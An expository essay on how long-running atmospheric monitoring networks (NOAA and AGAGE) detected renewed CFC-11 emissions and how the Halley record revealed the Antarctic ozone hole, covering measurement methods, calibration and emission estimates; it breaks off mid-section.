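# Long-running background monitoring as a way to find harms nobody was looking for, in the atmosphere and in AI

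## How the global networks measure the air, and what "untargeted" means

In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and partner institutions reported that somebody was probably making the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 again. Governments had agreed to end production by 2010 and had reported almost none since 2006, but Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had risen by up to a quarter after 2012. Their evidence came from routine air samples of a kind NOAA has collected since 1977, not from factory inspections.

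The discovery shows what untargeted monitoring can do. The term means measuring many quantities repeatedly without a prior hypothesis about which harm will appear. Such monitoring depends on a baseline, a record of what was normal, against which a later change stands out. The word "untargeted" doesn't fit the atmospheric networks exactly, because the people who built them had particular gases in mind, including CFC-11.

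### CFCs, ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them as refrigerants and aerosol propellants, and to form the bubbles in insulating foam. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift intact into the stratosphere, the layer that begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and crop damage (Associated Press, 2018). CFC-11 alone still supplies a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere.

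Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to deal with this. According to *The Montreal Protocol*, a page by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the treaty regulates the production and consumption of nearly 100 chemicals, and every country has ratified it. The timetable for CFCs, which UNEP publishes as *Article 2A*, first froze production and consumption at 1986 levels, then cut them to 25 per cent of those levels from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. Producers could still make a shrinking quantity for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries until that allowance fell to zero in 2010.

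*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in the University of Oslo's copy, defines a country's production as what it makes minus whatever it destroys and whatever it uses entirely as feedstock, meaning a chemical used up in making another chemical. Gas already inside a manufactured product is not a controlled substance, so the limits don't cover a foam panel full of CFC-11, which leaks for decades. Chemists call the gas still held in foams, refrigerators and other products the bank. Montzka and colleagues worked with a figure of 1,420 gigagrams (Gg) for the CFC-11 bank in 2008, mostly in foams; a gigagram is one thousand tonnes.

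So CFC-11 was bound to keep entering the air legally after 2010. Anyone watching for violations had to work out whether more was escaping than the bank could explain. The treaty's records could not settle this, because governments supply the figures. Parties must report all CFC production, including production for exempt uses, to UNEP's Ozone Secretariat, according to NOAA's fact sheet on the discovery, *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). If a government does not know about a producer, or does not report it, that producer's output is missing from the records.

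The gases worth monitoring have also kept changing. Industry first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. The treaty is now phasing out HCFCs too, and industry has replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added 18 HFCs to the treaty, by UNEP's count. Each substitution put gases into the air that the first monitoring programmes had no reason to measure.

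### Two networks, built differently

NOAA's programme began in 1977 at five remote sites: Point Barrow in Alaska, Niwot Ridge in Colorado, Mauna Loa in Hawaii, American Samoa and the South Pole. Station staff filled steel flasks in pairs and sent them to the laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which analysed them for only three gases: nitrous oxide, CFC-11 and CFC-12. By June 2015, the programme had 16 sites and public results for 25 gases, according to NOAA's history of the project, *HATS Flask Sampling Program*.

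For their 2018 study, Montzka and colleagues used the 12 most remote of these sites. Staff there fill a pair of flasks about once a week, and only when the wind blows from a clean direction. They fill two at the same moment because a difference between the samples shows that something has gone wrong with one of them. The actual rate is somewhat lower than weekly, at 0.78 to 0.85 pairs a week in NOAA's summary for 2004 to 2013, partly because the wind is not always suitable. At six sites, automated instruments also analyse the air on site several times a day.

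The other network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), puts its laboratories at the stations. Universities and research institutes in several countries run it, with money from NASA and other national agencies. It began in 1978 as the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment (ALE), then became the Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (GAGE) before taking its present name (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018, *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases*).

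| Programme | Years | Stations | Gases | Readings per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 1978–1981 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GAGE | 1982–1992 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| AGAGE, improved GAGE-type instruments | from 1993 | 5 | up to 10 | 36 |
| AGAGE, "Medusa" instruments | from the 2000s | 10 (in 2018) | over 50 | 20 |

Most of the stations are on coasts or mountains, such as Mace Head on the west coast of Ireland and Cape Grim in Tasmania. They sample background air, which is well mixed, far from local pollution, and can represent a whole latitude band or hemisphere. A handful of stations is enough because these gases last long enough to mix globally. CFC-11 lasts around half a century, while air crosses between the two hemispheres in about a year.

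The two designs have complementary weaknesses. NOAA analyses flasks from every site on the same machines, so small differences between sites are reliable. But it deliberately takes its weekly samples in clean wind, so they miss most pollution. AGAGE's frequent readings catch plumes that pass over a station within hours, and those plumes carry information about nearby sources.

### How a sample of air becomes a number

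Each analysis gives a mole fraction, the share of air molecules that are a given gas. For these gases, chemists express it in parts per trillion (ppt). CFC-11 was at 230 ppt in 2016, according to the table in Prinn and colleagues, which also lists HFC-236fa at 0.15 ppt.

To measure such scarce gases, a Medusa instrument draws two litres of air through traps chilled to about −165 °C. It heats and cools the traps in a set order, which keeps the trace gases and removes the nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide that would otherwise swamp them. A stream of carrier gas then pushes the sample through a gas chromatograph, a long thin tube with a coated inner wall. One of NOAA's is 60 metres long and a quarter of a millimetre wide. Compounds cling to the coating to different degrees, so they come out at different times.

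The gases then reach a detector. Older instruments use electron capture, in which molecules containing chlorine readily absorb free electrons and the detector measures the drop in current. Newer ones use a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and counts those of a chosen mass. NOAA identifies CFC-11 mainly by a fragment with a mass of 103 units. Both methods produce a row of peaks, and the size of each peak depends on how much of the gas was present.

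Instruments drift, so a peak alone doesn't give a concentration. Operators therefore run air of known composition from a cylinder between the real samples and compare the peaks. Chemists establish the known composition by weighing. They add a weighed quantity of pure gas to a weighed quantity of clean air, dilute it to the parts-per-trillion range and use the result as a primary standard. For AGAGE, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California makes these standards and uses them to check a set of reference tanks. It then uses the tanks to calibrate each station's cylinder before it goes to the station and again after it comes back.

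The 2018 discovery depended on this dull work, because a slow drift in the contents of a cylinder looks like a slow change in the atmosphere. The unexpected part of the CFC-11 signal was about 1 ppt a year, against a background of more than 200 ppt. Montzka and colleagues could take it seriously because repeated checks showed that the scale for their mass spectrometer had stayed consistent to better than 0.1 ppt between 2010 and 2017.

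Sample containers can also distort the measurements. NOAA found that methyl bromide and some other gases degrade in steel flasks at dry sites such as the South Pole, so it switched to glass there. But the glass flasks contaminated samples with different gases, probably from their Teflon seals. No flask suits every compound, so the choice of flask affects which gases can be measured well, even in a programme meant to measure everything.

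AGAGE then separates background air from pollution with a statistical procedure that Western, Rigby and colleagues (2025) detail in *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases*. For each day, the program takes all readings of a gas from 60 days before to 60 days after. It fits a smooth curve to the daily minima and subtracts it to remove the seasonal cycle and the trend. It then finds the median of the remaining values and calculates the scatter from only those below it. For most of these gases, nearby pollution can only raise a reading, so the lower half gives a fair idea of how much clean air varies by itself.

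Readings within three times that scatter of the median count as background. The program repeats the procedure on the remaining readings, excludes doubtful ones next to a polluted one, and averages the rest for the month. Because the curve moves with the data, a gradual rise over several years stays in the background record, while a plume lasting a few hours drops out. AGAGE flags the plumes instead of deleting them, and researchers later use them to work out emissions from nearby regions. Its software also stores the raw output of every analysis, so the team can recalculate the whole record when a calibration changes.

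NOAA and AGAGE check each other's measurements. Staff at six AGAGE stations also fill NOAA flasks, and the two groups exchange calibration tanks. These comparisons reveal errors. From 2008 to 2012, NOAA's electron-capture results showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's did, a difference of roughly a tenth of the total decline. The gap became negligible only when NOAA revised its scale in 2016. Some researchers have argued for a single central calibration laboratory. AGAGE opposes this, arguing that two independent scales protect both networks against a mistake that neither would notice alone.

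Both networks publish their data. AGAGE now releases measurements of 45 gases, most recently in *The dataset of in-situ measurements of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (2026). The network aims to archive readings 12 to 18 months after taking them, and holds back data on a new gas until a peer-reviewed paper about it has appeared. Western and colleagues advise readers to treat emission estimates for the most recent two years as preliminary, since some calibration tanks may still be at the stations. This checking accounts for part of the detection delay, the time between the start of a harm and its recognition.

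### From concentrations to emissions

A concentration by itself says little about who is emitting what. To get from one to the other, scientists need the gas's atmospheric lifetime, the average time it stays in the air before something destroys it. If *B* is the total amount in the air, *τ* the lifetime and *E* the yearly emissions, then

*E* = d*B*/d*t* + *B*/*τ*

A gas's emissions over a year equal the change in the amount in the air plus the amount destroyed. Suppose the air holds 6,000 Gg of a gas with a lifetime of 60 years, which is close to the figures for CFC-11. Destruction removes 100 Gg a year. If the total falls by 100 Gg in a year, nobody is emitting the gas, but if it falls by only 50 Gg, emissions must have been 50 Gg.

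This method gives a top-down estimate of emissions. A bottom-up estimate adds up reported production, use and leakage. The two should agree, and when they don't, either the reports are incomplete or scientists have misjudged how the atmosphere removes the gas.

The second possibility is real, since Montzka and colleagues cite a best estimate of 52 years for the lifetime of CFC-11, with a range of 43 to 67. In the example above, a lifetime of 43 years would imply emissions of about 90 Gg a year, and one of 67 years only about 40. That is a wide margin when trying to show that a country has broken a treaty. Changes in emissions are much easier to estimate than their level, though. If the yearly fall in atmospheric CFC-11 shrinks from 50 Gg to 25 Gg, emissions have risen by about 25 Gg a year whichever lifetime is right, provided the lifetime hasn't changed. A long, consistent record is therefore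 more useful than a single very accurate survey.

In practice, the calculation has to allow for where the gas is released and how air moves. AGAGE's standard model divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes (four bands of latitude at three heights). Researchers run it with a first guess at emissions, then rerun it with one extra gigagram released in each surface box in turn to see how much the concentrations change. They then solve for the emissions that best fit the measurements without straying too far from the emission growth they expected. This is a simple form of inverse modelling, which uses a model of air movement to infer where measured pollution came from and how much was released.

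With 12 sites, Montzka and colleagues could determine the global average of CFC-11 to within 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, which left an uncertainty of 1.5 to 3 Gg (1,500 to 3,000 tonnes) in a year's emissions. A secret plant that leaked a few hundred tonnes a year would therefore not have been detectable in the global figures.

### Three senses of "untargeted"

ALE had a definite target. Its founders set out to measure what were then the five major ozone-depleting gases, above all CFC-11 and CFC-12, and to find out how long the man-made ones lasted in the air. They took emissions from industry data and solved the equation above for the lifetime. Forty years later, Montzka and colleagues used the same kind of measurements, but took the lifetime as roughly known and solved for emissions.

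CFC-11 was always on the network's list of gases to measure, but nobody was looking for new production after the ban. In this case, "untargeted" has its most modest meaning, which is that a listed gas behaves unexpectedly. To detect the change, the network only had to keep measuring CFC-11 with its existing instruments after the problem appeared to be solved, when a programme designed around current worries might well have stopped.

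Finding a gas that is on no list is harder. One of AGAGE's aims is to identify new long-lived gases, and its members were the first to track several in the air, including sulfuryl fluoride, a fumigant, and nitrogen trifluoride, which the electronics industry uses. Stored samples of old air can then show when such a gas first appeared. But the equipment registers a compound only if it survives the cold traps, passes through the column and produces fragments of a mass that the operators have chosen to record. A chemist then has to investigate the unfamiliar peak.

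Neither kind of discovery includes finding an effect that nobody predicted. Somebody had to measure the ozone over Antarctica to find out what chlorine compounds were doing to it, because even a perfect record of every such compound in the air would not have revealed the effect.

In a targeted test, unlike all of these, someone names a hazard in advance, decides what evidence it would leave and looks for that evidence. An inspector who checks a chemical plant for CFC-11 is running a targeted test, and so is a laboratory that questions an AI model about nerve agents to see whether it will help make one. Such tests can be very sensitive, and a positive result also identifies the source, which flasks of air filled on a Hawaiian volcano can't do as exactly. But with reported production close to zero, an inspector in 2013 would have had little reason to pick CFC-11 out of nearly 100 controlled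 chemicals, and no idea which factory to visit.

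## The Antarctic ozone hole: a long record and a data filter

The measurements that revealed the ozone loss came from Halley, a British research station on a floating Antarctic ice shelf. Scientists began taking readings there in 1956 for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide measurement campaign, long before anyone suspected CFCs of harming ozone. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), of the British Antarctic Survey (BAS), which ran the station, published the results in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They reported that the amount of ozone above Antarctica in spring had dropped steeply and suggested that chlorine was responsible.

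### What a normal October looked like

Halley's instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one strongly and the other weakly, so the difference between them and the height of the Sun give the amount of ozone overhead. The result is in Dobson units (DU). The global average is about 300 DU, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure.

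Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, expected ozone at Halley to follow the seasonal pattern of Spitsbergen in the Arctic, shifted by six months. In a passage that the British Antarctic Survey reproduces, he recalled that the readings for September and October 1956 were about 150 units lower than he expected. He suspected the operator or the equipment until the same thing happened a year later. The polar vortex, a ring of winds that isolates the air over the pole in winter, lasts longer into spring in the south and keeps ozone low until it breaks up. Normal October ozone at Halley was therefore about 300 DU, which scientists knew only because they had measured it. If the readings had begun in 1983, scientists might have mistaken a value below 200 DU for another natural peculiarity of the Antarctic.

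| October average | Dobson at Halley (DU) | Satellite over Halley (DU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–75 (typical) | 300 | – |
| 1978 | 285 | – |
| 1979 | 261 | 275 |
| 1980 | 227 | 235 |
| 1981 | 247 | 248 |
| 1982 | 239 | 221 |
| 1983 | below 200 | – |
| 1996 | 149 | – |

The first and last rows are BAS figures. Bowman (1986) estimated the Halley values for 1978 to 1982 from the graph in the BAS paper and listed satellite measurements beside them. The 1983 figure comes from the University of Reading. The loss occurred only in spring, and had reached about 30 per cent by the time Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986) tried to explain it in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. By 1987 it exceeded 50 per cent, according to *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter of an international assessment.

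### How BAS found the decline

The readings were a low priority. Jonathan Shanklin recalled in *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, an essay for the National Library of Scotland, that observers made up to a dozen measurements a day and that working out each value with log tables and a slide rule took about ten minutes. When he joined BAS in 1977, there was a backlog of readings on paper going back to 1972. His superior, Joseph Farman, had reviewed the older data in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) and found only small long-term trends.

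BAS then held an open day in Cambridge. Scientists had suggested that exhaust from Concorde or CFCs from spray cans might damage the ozone layer, which Shanklin thought unlikely. To reassure visitors, he compared that year's readings with those from a decade earlier. He expected them to match, but the newer October values were lower.

Jon Shanklin recalled in an interview (Norton 1999, *Jon Shanklin*) that Farman was not persuaded. The vortex breaks up at a different time each year, so one low October meant little. An earlier BAS analysis had found that the southern autumn was the best season to look for a change, because ozone varies least from day to day then. This was sensible advice, but anyone who measured only in autumn would have missed the hole.

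Shanklin worked backwards through the backlog until he could plot the lowest spring value for each year. The graph showed a systematic decline, and he wrote a draft paper in November 1984. He thought the backlog might have helped him, because people who process readings as they arrive tend to look at the current year, whereas he came to the data after a long gap with no idea what to expect.

With hindsight, BAS can see signs of the loss in data from 1976, so detection came about nine years late. The observers recorded the decline throughout, and much of the delay arose later, in Cambridge. But quick analysis in 1984 could not have replaced the readings from the 1950s and 1960s, which station staff took without this use in mind. Such records are also easy to interrupt. BAS closed Halley for the winter from 2017 because the ice shelf might break, and it lost the spring readings of 2017 and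 2018, according to its final ozone bulletin (British Antarctic Survey, 2019). It resumed measurements in 2019 with an automated Dobson, BBC News reported in *UK Antarctic base restores ozone monitoring*.

### Ruling out a fault

One ageing instrument could have caused the fall of a third in the ozone readings. Dobson number 31 had been at Halley since 1968, according to the British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data*. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin brought a new instrument, number 123, and ran the two side by side for a fortnight. BAS had bought number 123 mainly to rotate instruments between stations, but the low readings were another reason to check the old one.

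The hut had room for only one Dobson, so the new one stood outside on cardboard laid over the snow, at about −12 °C. The cold revealed an error in the manufacturer's temperature correction. Shanklin worked out a better correction by scanning across a wavelength band that ozone absorbs, and with it the two instruments agreed. The new Dobson then recorded the very low springs of 1983 and 1984, so the decline continued after the change of instrument.

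Monthly tests with standard lamps gave no sign that the instrument behaved differently in spring. Dirt on the optics would have affected all the wavelengths together, and its effect would have largely cancelled out because operators compare wavelengths in pairs. The decline continued even though the observers changed every two years. Shanklin found it very hard to think of a fault that would lower readings in October but not in March. He considered the calibration accurate only to about 10 per cent, but the fall was much larger.

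Faraday, a BAS station about ten degrees of latitude north of Halley, also had a Dobson and recorded falling spring values, but the signal was weaker. Faraday lies near the edge of the vortex, where ozone can change by half from one day to the next, so its readings supported Halley's but could not have established the decline alone. Shanklin also checked published records from other Antarctic stations and found plausible decreases, though these stations had patchier records or were less well placed.

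Farman still wanted an explanation, which he thought essential for publication in *Nature*. The paper went to the journal around Christmas 1984.

### Why nobody had predicted it

Scientists expected CFCs to destroy ozone, but elsewhere and in much smaller amounts. Their models predicted the first losses about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on NASA's satellite measurements, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that this was expected to reduce total ozone by only about 1 per cent a decade, averaged over the globe. Ozone varies so much naturally that scientists did not expect to see the change for ten years or longer. Farman and colleagues identified a further weakness in the models they cited, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° N. Researchers often took the results as global estimates by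 default.

The models lacked the chemistry that takes place on Antarctic clouds. In winter, air between about 14 and 20 kilometres up cools below −78 °C and clouds form. Reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine from CFCs into a form that destroys ozone once the Sun returns. The same layer over the Arctic is about 10 °C warmer on average, so severe losses there are fairly rare.

Farman and colleagues were right that chlorine and cold were involved, but the mechanism they proposed relied mainly on the balance between two nitrogen oxides. Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and an aircraft campaign in 1987 produced the decisive evidence for chlorine, as the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) recounts in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*. BAS had therefore established the ozone loss before anyone could correctly explain it.

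Two rival explanations were still credible in 1985. One was that ozone-poor air was rising from below, although Farman and colleagues had found no apparent change in the circulation. The other was the solar cycle. Satellite researchers had data for only part of a cycle, during which ozone and solar activity had declined together. Halley's record covered more than one full cycle, and Shanklin thought this should have ruled out the Sun immediately.

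### What the satellite team saw

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since late 1978, yet BAS published first. First-hand accounts of what happened to the data, and of when NASA noticed the low values, differ from the popular explanation that NASA's software threw those values away. *The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives the popular version, telling students that scientists instructed the computer to "ignore" readings outside the expected range.

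The satellite's mapping instrument recorded ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back into space. To convert this into an amount of ozone, the software chose from 21 standard profiles as a starting assumption about how ozone varies with height. Scientists had built these profiles from earlier measurements, and their total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 DU. Results far outside that range were unreliable, so the software flagged anything below 180 DU as a possible error. Nobody had reported a trustworthy value that low before 1983.

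The flagged values stayed in the files. Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, explained this to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who was trying to trace the story. Pukelsheim printed the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague who had answered a television interviewer's question but had not been directly involved in the processing.

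NASA was processing its data about nine months late. Bhartia and McPeters date the processing of the October 1983 data to June 1984, while McPeters's earlier letter gives July and Schmidt gives August. Whichever date is right, the team noticed a sudden jump in flags well before the BAS paper appeared. The team suspected the satellite, which was years past its design lifetime, and looked for a ground station to check it against. The only suitable data came from the South Pole, where the Dobson had recorded a normal 300 DU. Operators there had used the wrong wavelengths but did not report the error until 1986.

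Halley's readings would have settled the matter, but BAS did not send them to the international archive that NASA used. Shanklin had written to a NASA centre in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed his low values, but the letter reached a group that worked with balloons and rockets, and nobody at NASA had yet processed that month's data. Japanese scientists had also measured unusually low ozone at their Syowa station in 1982, but their conference report drew little attention.

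New South Pole readings finally supported the satellite data in October 1984. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, where Bhartia showed the first map of the hole. Schmidt, who had often repeated the standard story, obtained a copy of the abstract. It is good evidence that NASA had its result before BAS published, but only Bhartia and McPeters's own account supports their further claim that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

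Farman remained critical. In an oral-history interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he accepted that NASA had not deleted anything, but said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and that "no-one was looking at it". He was an outsider to NASA, and the abstract is evidence against the strongest version of his complaint. But he was right that a monthly report of how much data the software rejected would have been an easy and obvious safeguard.

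An earlier episode partly supports his criticism. In 1978 Thomas Kleespies, a programmer on the NASA ozone team, plotted where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970–71. One of the eight kinds of failure, ozone below about 200 DU, clustered over Antarctica. Kleespies (2015) recalls in *Discovering the ozone hole* that the senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion. He regards the cluster as an early sign of ozone destruction, which is doubtful because Halley's October averages were still normal in those years and air movements can create small patches of low ozone. Still, random errors would not have clustered over one continent, so the pattern deserved an explanation.

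The filter also does not explain everything NASA missed. Bowman's satellite figures for Halley fell by a fifth between 1979 and 1982 without going below 180 DU. The team overlooked this decline partly because the instruments had deteriorated within a year of launch. An expert panel judged them unfit to detect the small changes that models predicted, and NASA had no correction until about 1983. An instrument too poor to detect a change of 1 per cent may still detect one of 20 per cent, but nobody expected a change that large.

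Once NASA extended its set of profiles to lower ozone amounts, the satellite data showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent, which Halley's measurements could not show. Stolarski's *Nimbus 7 SBUV/TOMS Measurements of the Springtime Antarctic Ozone Hole* described a sharply confined hole shaped much like the polar vortex. The satellite's longer-term trends, which Stolarski's team published in August 1986, also matched Halley's low values for 1983.

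The old profiles had caused some errors that counting flags would not have revealed. A companion instrument on the same satellite estimated the amount of ozone at each height, and its software also started from a typical profile. McPeters, Hudson and colleagues (1986) found in *The vertical ozone distribution in the Antarctic ozone minimum measured by SBUV* that NASA had archived wrong values for the lower part of the ozone layer because no typical profile applied inside the hole. With a more realistic starting profile, the results came much closer to measurements from Japanese balloons launched at Syowa.

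## CFC-11: how a slower decline revealed new emissions

October ozone over Halley had been roughly steady for two decades before it fell, so the loss was plain once Shanklin plotted it. The CFC-11 signal was harder to see because the gas never stopped declining. Its concentration fell by 2.1 ppt a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. The continued decline would have reassured anyone who just wanted to know whether the treaty was working. Scientists could recognise a problem only if they knew how fast CFC-11 should have been falling.

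### The decline that should have sped up

CFC-11 lasts around half a century in the air, so if all emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by about 2 per cent a year, or over 4 ppt a year at mid-2010s levels. The actual decline was slower because old foam was still leaking CFC-11. With no new production, the amount left to leak would shrink and emissions would fall, so the decline should have sped up towards the 2 per cent limit. Montzka and colleagues cite projections in which it became 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002.

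Instead the rate stayed the same for a decade. The table shows the team's emissions estimates, with uncertainties of one standard deviation, beside the production governments reported to UNEP. The last column shows when NOAA had the data for each estimate, because the method needs measurements up to the middle of the following year.

| Year | Emissions (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) | Data complete |
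|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54.4 ± 2.1 | 31.8 | mid-2003 |
| 2006 | 50.8 ± 2.4 | 10.9 | mid-2007 |
| 2010 | 51.1 ± 4.7 | 0.4 | mid-2011 |
| 2012 | 50.9 ± 2.3 | 0.3 | mid-2013 |
| 2013 | 58.7 ± 5.3 | 0.0 | mid-2014 |
| 2014 | 68.9 ± 2.3 | 0.1 | mid-2015 |
| 2015 | 64.8 ± 2.2 | – | mid-2016 |
| 2016 | 68.0 ± 6.4 | – | mid-2017 |

Between 2002 and 2012, reported production of CFC-11 fell from 32 Gg to almost nothing, yet emissions barely changed. This was an early warning, but the 2018 paper doesn't explain it and says only that it suggests a gap in scientists' understanding of the gas's sources and sinks. The other two main CFCs, CFC-12 and CFC-113, behaved more or less as expected.

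*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) later provided part of the explanation. It reworked the estimates for the governments that belong to the treaty and, after correcting for year-to-year changes in air movement, found that emissions fell somewhat between 2002 and 2012. A bottom-up inventory still implied a much steeper fall, to under 20 Gg by 2019, but that figure depends on assumptions about how long people keep old cooling equipment and what happens to foam in landfill. The gap between the two estimates could therefore have had several innocent causes, so it was weak evidence of a treaty violation.

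### Three signs of new emissions

All three of NOAA's measurement systems, the automated instruments and the two kinds of flask detector, showed the decline in CFC-11 slowing after 2012, even though the team calibrates the mass spectrometer separately from the other instruments. Montzka reports in *Guiding ozone layer recovery with effective science and policy* that the slowdown appeared at every site, first in the northern hemisphere and later in the southern.

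AGAGE's stations also recorded the slowdown. Chipperfield and colleagues add evidence from a satellite instrument that measures CFC-11 at altitudes between 5.5 and 10.5 kilometres. The decline there slowed from 1.2 to about 0.5 per cent a year. An instrument fault could hardly have produced the same change in all these records.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also grew. Nearly all emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the gas takes time to spread south, so concentrations are always slightly higher in the north. The difference widens when emissions rise, and in the 2018 analysis it had grown by 50 per cent since 2012. NOAA pointed out that the decline had last been this slow, and the difference this large, in the late 1990s, when factories were still reporting more than 50 Gg of production a year.

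Slower mixing between the hemispheres would also have widened the difference. Montzka and colleagues checked whether mixing had slowed by using HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, whose emissions are also mostly northern. Slower mixing could explain the CFC-11 data without extra emissions only if the mixing time had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years, but measurements of the other two gases showed that it had changed by less than a tenth.

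Even so, neither the slowdown nor the wider difference between the hemispheres proved that emissions had risen. The decline would also have slowed if the stratosphere had destroyed less CFC-11 or if less stratospheric air had mixed downwards. If such a change had been concentrated in the north, it could have affected the hemispheric difference too.

The third, more direct sign came from flasks of air that staff had filled at Mauna Loa, an observatory 3,400 metres up a Hawaiian volcano. In autumn, winds sometimes bring traces of Asian pollution there. This air contains more HCFC-22, carbon monoxide and dichloromethane, an industrial solvent. The levels of these three gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to vary with them only after 2012. The team used a weather model to trace the air's path over the previous 30 days and found that the samples with more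 CFC-11 had had more contact with the surface of eastern Asia.

*2019 Governor's Awards for High-Impact Research Project Nomination Form* (Butler, 2019), by the director of the NOAA division that runs the network, puts the extra variation in CFC-11 at about half a per cent, or roughly 1 ppt. This small change was convincing because measurements of the other gases showed that Asian pollution had been reaching Hawaii all along, so a shift in the wind could not explain why CFC-11 had begun to arrive with it.

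NOAA had not planned this comparison, because its sampling is meant to avoid pollution. But the laboratory measures dozens of gases in each flask, so the team already had the data for every autumn back to 2009. A programme that measured only CFC-11 would have found some unusually high readings at one site but would have had no way to interpret them.

The team also roughly estimated how much CFC-11 China was emitting. They knew approximately how much HCFC-22 China emitted, and the Mauna Loa samples showed how much CFC-11 accompanied it. Together these implied CFC-11 emissions of 30 to 40 Gg a year in 2014–2017, 10 to 35 Gg more than earlier estimates for 2008–2009. The team warned that their data could not firmly identify the source.

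### Turning the slowdown into tonnes

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large an increase the slowdown implies. As an illustration, treat the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

*E* = *m* × (d*C*/d*t* + *C*/*τ*)

This is the earlier equation with the concentration *C*, in ppt, in place of the total amount. The mass of CFC-11 that raises the concentration by 1 ppt is *m*. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, so 1 ppt is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles of CFC-11, or about 24 Gg at 137 grams a mole.

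The 2018 paper mainly uses a lifetime of 57.5 years. A typical concentration for 2002–2012 is 245 ppt, falling by 2.1 ppt a year:

24 × (−2.1 + 245/57.5) = 24 × (−2.1 + 4.26) ≈ 52 Gg a year

From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration was about 230 ppt, falling by 1.0 ppt a year:

24 × (−1.0 + 230/57.5) = 24 × (−1.0 + 4.0) = 72 Gg a year

Emissions in this illustration rise by about 20 Gg a year, more than Montzka and colleagues found. Their main model gave emissions of 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year for 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 Gg a year, or about 25 per cent.

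The gap arises partly because the illustration uses the two years in which CFC-11 declined most slowly, while the paper averages over three calendar years. Small differences in the rate change the result considerably. If the decline were 1.2 ppt a year instead of 1.0, the second result would be 67 Gg.

The single-box model also overestimates the increase, because it applies any change at the surface to the whole atmosphere at once. The paper's model has three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, which takes about two years to exchange air with the others. After emissions rise, the stratosphere lags behind, so the total amount of CFC-11 in the air has changed by less than it would have if the whole atmosphere matched the surface readings.

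The assumed lifetime again has little effect on the rise. With 52 years instead of 57.5, the illustration gives 63 and 82 Gg, so the rise is still about 20 Gg.

The choice of baseline matters much more. The 13 Gg rise is measured against earlier emissions, but emissions should have been falling without new production. *The surprising case of CFC-11* (Montzka, 2020) put emissions 25 to 30 Gg a year above what scientists had expected. Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that the total excess for 2012–2019 was 70 Gg relative to the 2008–2012 average, but between 120 and 440 Gg relative to the expected decline, depending mainly on how fast the old bank was leaking.

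Air measurements also detect only the gas that escapes. The most likely use for new CFC-11 was insulating foam, and Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that only 25 to 45 per cent of the gas escapes during gas production, foam manufacture and installation. The rest is added to the bank. Production was therefore probably two to four times the extra emissions.

### Testing the innocent explanations

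The most serious alternative explanation was a change in atmospheric circulation. Air that sinks from the stratosphere has lost some of its CFC-11, so it dilutes the CFC-11 in the air below. If less of this air sinks, CFC-11 at the ground declines more slowly even if emissions have not increased.

To test this, Montzka and colleagues fed records of winds and temperatures into two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. When they first ran the models with the higher emissions they had calculated, the simulated CFC-11 declined even more slowly after 2012 than the real gas did. Most of this mismatch disappeared when they repeated the winds of 2012 in every later year, so the winds had contributed to the slowdown.

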